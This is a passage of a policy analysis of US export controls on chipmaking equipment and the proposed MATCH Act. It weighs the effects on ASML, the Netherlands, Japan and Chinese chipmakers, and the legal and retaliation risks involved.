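If the 33 per cent share for 2025 applies to all of ASML's revenue, the company earned about €10.8 billion in China that year (0.33 × 32.7). If its total revenue for 2026 came to €40 billion, a 20 per cent share would be €8 billion. Revenue from China would then have fallen by about a quarter, although China's share fell by about 40 per cent. ASML normally reports regional shares only for new machines, not servicing, so its 2025 revenue from China may have been lower and the fall smaller.

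It is unclear how much of that decline the controls caused. Chinese companies that bought years of capacity in advance would order less now whatever the rules, and Beijing has been pushing its factories towards domestic suppliers. Revenue figures also don't separate machines for car chips from machines for advanced processors. The clearest effect of the controls is that ASML has delivered no EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories that want to make advanced chips have to rely on repeated DUV exposures.

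Because Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled machines, restricting servicing would affect them sooner than restricting new sales. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, well before a three-year reserve of machines ran out. The Dutch government allows most of this maintenance, but the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would block it.

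## US exemptions for allies and pressure on them to match US rules

In 2019, US officials had to persuade the Dutch government to keep an ASML EUV machine out of China because the machine contained too little American content to come under US rules, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a piece in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. BIS has since claimed authority over much more foreign-made equipment, while exempting many allied countries. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to match US restrictions and impose US controls on exports from those that missed it.

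### Lithography machines with any US content

In its October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the usual 25 per cent minimum of controlled American content for some lithography machines. Any controlled American part was then enough to bring an immersion DUV machine under US rules if its overlay was above 1.50 nanometres and no more than 2.40, and it was going to a factory that makes advanced chips.

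The provision does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan had listed immersion machines in July 2023, so Nikon never needed an American licence under this provision. The Dutch list stopped at 1.50 nanometres, so ASML needed one until the Netherlands extended its list in September 2024.

The exemption gave the Dutch government a reason to control the machines itself, because that was the only way to take the licensing decisions back from Washington. Amuse on X cites the episode as evidence that Washington can align its allies without new legislation. However, the change took eleven months and left machines with an overlay above 2.40 nanometres uncontrolled. The exemption also depends only on whether a country lists the machine, so it would still apply if the Dutch government approved every licence application.

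### The December 2024 rules

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its equipment controls beyond lithography with two new foreign direct product (FDP) rules. It had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Companies had to comply by 31 December.

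One rule covers the most sensitive equipment when the seller knows that it is going to Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only in deals involving companies that BIS has marked with "footnote 5" on the Entity List because it links them to China's production of advanced chips. It applies if a marked company is the buyer or another party to the deal, or if the equipment will go into something that the company makes or buys.

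A foreign machine can come under either rule because of a single chip inside it. BIS presumes that chip factories everywhere use at least one tool that is American or based on American technology. So if a South Korean etching machine has an ordinary processor on its control board, the manufacturer has to treat the machine as covered unless it can show otherwise. A separate provision removes the minimum-content test for machines that contain certain American chips.

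### Who is exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 exempt countries. They are every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. BIS says it exempted the listed countries because they belong to multilateral export-control regimes and have the legal authority to control important equipment. That does not explain the absence of South Korea, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Six weeks later, BIS put South Korea and Taiwan in the top tier of its worldwide AI-chip rule, so their absence from the equipment list does not mean BIS generally distrusted them.

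Unlike the lithography provision, the list does not require a country to control the same machines as the United States. A country outside the list can be exempt from the rule on the most sensitive equipment if it adopts equivalent controls. Under the footnote 5 rule, only countries in A:5, such as South Korea, have this option.

The table shows when the two FDP rules would require a US licence for three machines wanted by a Chinese factory with a footnote 5 mark. The first machine is on the most sensitive list. The second is in ECCN 3B993, which includes the immersion DUV machines described above. The third is a less sensitive machine that the footnote 5 rule still covers.

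| Seller and place of shipment | Most sensitive machine | Machine in 3B993 | Less sensitive machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | no | no | no |
| Japanese company, from Japan | no | no | no |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | yes, unless Seoul has an equivalent control | yes, unless Seoul has an equivalent control | no |
| Taiwanese company, from Taiwan | yes, unless Taipei has an equivalent control | yes | yes |
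| Israeli company, from Israel | yes, unless Israel has an equivalent control | yes | yes |
| Singaporean company, from Singapore | yes, unless Singapore has an equivalent control | yes | yes |
| Malaysian company, from Malaysia | yes, unless Malaysia has an equivalent control | yes | yes |
| Dutch company, from Malaysia | yes, unless Malaysia has an equivalent control | yes | no |
| American company, from Malaysia | yes, unless Malaysia has an equivalent control | yes | yes |
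| Chinese company's subsidiary, from the Netherlands | yes | yes | no |

A Dutch or Japanese seller may still need a licence from its own government. The rule's exempt list does not include the United States, so an American toolmaker with a factory in Malaysia faces the same requirement as a Malaysian toolmaker.

The footnote 5 rule could have moved sales from Taiwan to Japan. To limit this, BIS normally reviews an application case by case if a foreign machine that doesn't need a US licence can do the same job. A Taiwanese supplier therefore has a better chance of getting a US licence when a Japanese competitor can sell the factory a similar machine without one.

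South Korea can end the US requirement for its own exporters in both categories by adopting equivalent controls. Taiwan has less to gain, because matching the American list would not free its companies from the footnote 5 rule. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own list of restricted customers, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to sell controlled goods to either. The American exemption, however, depends on controls over particular machines rather than particular buyers.

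### What the MATCH Act would require

The 2024 rules left the Netherlands and Japan free to decide how strictly to control their own companies. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would limit that freedom. Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties, and four senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was 36 to 8, according to Amuse on X.

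The table shows how the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) differs from the text before the House committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
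| Immersion DUV machines | all of them | apparently all, through a modified US control entry |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an earlier law |
| Servicing | licence, with a policy of denial | licence |
| US controls on an ally's exports | after officials certify that diplomacy has failed | unless officials certify that all allies have aligned |
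| Expiry | none | after five years |

Under either text, the process would run as follows:

1. US officials list the equipment that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient quantity for itself, and the Chinese factories that warrant restrictions.
2. They ask allied governments to refuse, as a rule, sales of that equipment anywhere in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. They also ask for strict controls on sales to the listed factories and for a licence requirement on servicing.
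3. At the deadline, they report to Congress which allies have complied.
4. The Commerce Department extends US controls to equipment from the others.

The third step works differently in the two texts. Under the Senate bill, US controls follow only if officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could delay certifying this. Under the House text, US controls follow unless officials certify that every ally has aligned, so inaction would lead to controls.

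Allies can use their own laws, but those laws must have the "same practical effect" as the American restrictions. The Dutch government would find this condition the hardest to meet. It already requires licences for many of these machines, but it decides applications case by case and has no general policy of refusal.

If ASML sold an immersion machine with an overlay of 3.0 nanometres to a Chinese company that makes chips for cars today, neither the Dutch list nor the lithography provision would cover the machine. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands would generally have to refuse the sale, even though the factory makes no advanced chips. If it didn't, the United States would try to block the sale. A sale to Samsung's existing memory plant in Xi'an would fall outside these countrywide controls, because they exempt existing factories that remain under foreign ownership.

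If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department could claim authority over its machines directly, and could also restrict what foreign manufacturers do with American components. The House text mentions deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, as one part that officials should consider. It also lists removing existing exemptions for allied countries as a possible method, so the Netherlands could lose the benefit of the 2024 list.

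Both texts define servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so an ASML engineer in Veldhoven who helped a Shanghai factory by telephone would need a licence. BIS had already told companies in December 2024 to resolve any doubt about whether a machine had the necessary export licence before agreeing to service it.

### The defence bill

The bill's sponsors have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees jointly called for this, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The scandal over Jensen Huang helped them. Before it, bills to restrict chip technology had stalled for more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all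 America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

By 4 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the combined text, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They expected the text within days, and press reports pointed to a vote in mid-December. The bill was not yet law, and the administration could still lobby for changes.

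Eastland also reports that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. This brings the text closer to the House version. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original bill as an attempt to write the controls into law. The softer wording would let the Commerce Department keep its discretion over servicing.

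The Hindustan Times says that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the House deadline of 240 days and the Senate's 150 days with the full extension. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, 240 days on 28 August, and the maximum of 300 days under the House text on 27 October.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the MATCH Act say that allied sales have undermined American controls. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls this the "allied gap" in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The gap also puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because foreign competitors may still be able to supply Chinese factories that they cannot.

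The sales figures support the first claim. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Hindustan Times cites an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese factories, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but others make ordinary chips, so the total overstates the capacity used for AI.

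John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. If he is right, ASML will lose its Chinese sales even if the Netherlands keeps allowing them, so blocking them now would cost less than it appears.

The existing controls still substantially hinder China's chipmaking. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips that Chinese factories make with DUV machines are usable, compared with a usual 80 per cent. At 40 per cent, a factory has to process twice as many wafers to produce the same number of usable chips, which takes more machines. A ban on new DUV sales would therefore limit how many AI chips China could make, but not immediately, because it has machines in reserve.

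The Senate text would also hurt makers of ordinary chips, because it makes no exception for Chinese-owned factories that produce only those chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. That could tighten supply for buyers of cars and appliances in other countries.

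### Objections from the Netherlands and Europe

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding on exports from the Netherlands. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told POLITICO the MATCH Act's reach was unacceptable between partners. On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the government's focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". On 3 December, Dutch members of parliament urged Congress to reject the bill, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026).

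The objection is stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. The United States can clearly refuse to export its own components to ASML. Its claim to authority is weaker when a machine comes under US rules only because it contains a chip made with an American tool. It is weakest for servicing, where a Dutch engineer may be repairing a Dutch machine that left the Netherlands legally.

Dutch ministers also complain that the United States is inconsistent, because it has approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China while asking its allies to sell less equipment there. The same defence bill may partly address this complaint. According to Eastland, it would also include a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. But the US government could still license the H200, which is a generation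 older, while Dutch companies lost sales of machines that make much weaker chips.

EU trade ministers have formally told US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer that they oppose the bill, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, which cites the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes.

### What ASML could lose

ASML forecasts revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Holding Aktie als Euro Stoxx 50 Verlierer am Mittag*. It expects 20 per cent of its revenue to come from China, which would be €8.6 billion to €9 billion. Zhang puts China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 29.1 per cent, or about €9.5 billion. ASML's Chinese revenue would therefore fall by only 5 to 10 per cent, much less than the fall in China's share of its sales.

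The estimates of what the bill would cost ASML measure different things:

| Source | Assumption | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen | full ban on servicing in China | 14 to 15 per cent of revenue |
| Bernstein, a broker | full ban on immersion DUV sales to China | 16 per cent of current revenue |
| JPMorgan | law takes effect in 2028, worst case | about 10 per cent below its revenue forecast |
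| Figures reported by IO+ | service revenue alone | $1 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Figures reported by IO+ | all Chinese sales | up to $9 billion |

Dassen's figure is hard to reconcile with the service revenue in the table. Fourteen per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue would be about €4.6 billion, several times what the company reportedly earns from servicing in China. His estimate makes more sense if it includes lost sales of new machines, since a factory has little reason to buy a machine that the manufacturer cannot maintain. If so, adding it to Bernstein's figure would count some sales twice.

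Dassen also argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Most of that growth came after the American, Dutch and Japanese controls, which fits Dassen's argument. But Chinese suppliers were gaining ground while ASML was selling large numbers of DUV machines in China, so continued sales would not necessarily stop them.

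A more specific warning is that if ASML could no longer service its machines in China, Chinese companies could hire its local engineers, take the machines apart and study how they work. Chinese companies already own hundreds of these machines and could dismantle one now, so the bigger risk from ending servicing is that experienced ASML staff in China could go to work for a domestic rival.

### Japan's position

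The bill could also hurt Japanese companies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as its main targets, and the Hindustan Times reports that Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. These companies use some of their profits from China to fund the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors.

Japan would face much the same legal problem as the Netherlands. METI can approve a sale to China if it sees no risk of military use, whereas the bill calls for allies to refuse such sales as a rule. Its limit for immersion machines is also 2.4 nanometres, so Japan would have to control more of Nikon's machines as well as change how it decides applications. The Hague and Brussels have opposed the bill more prominently than Tokyo has, but that does not mean Japan accepts it.

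### Chinese retaliation and the EU Blocking Statute

ASML could also face penalties in China for obeying the American law. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten to punish foreign companies heavily if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had a contract to maintain a machine in Shanghai and the United States refused a licence, ASML would have to break either Chinese or American rules. IO+ also expects Beijing to consider tighter limits on exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

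A Dutch minister says he has seen no sign of Chinese retaliation in his own talks and that Beijing regards the bill as an American matter, according to an NL Times report relayed by AktienCheck. That might change if the Netherlands adopted the restrictions itself to avoid US control. The Dutch government would then keep formal authority over its exports, but Beijing would hold it responsible for the restrictions.

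The EU is examining how it could counter the bill's reach outside the United States. One possibility is the Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them recover losses those laws cause. The EU would first have to add the MATCH Act to the laws the statute covers.

The statute has a poor record. The EU extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market. The statute would probably protect ASML even less, because the company needs American parts as well as American customers, and EU law cannot make a supplier in California deliver a light source. It could also expose ASML to a European penalty for obeying Washington, in addition to the Chinese one.

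The Dutch government therefore still relies mainly on negotiation. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the bill passes, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, intends to ask Washington not to enforce it. Such a request might succeed, since BIS left its own worldwide chip rule unenforced for eighteen months. However, BIS could abandon that rule itself, while the MATCH Act would order the Commerce Department to issue regulations by a fixed date and report to Congress on them.
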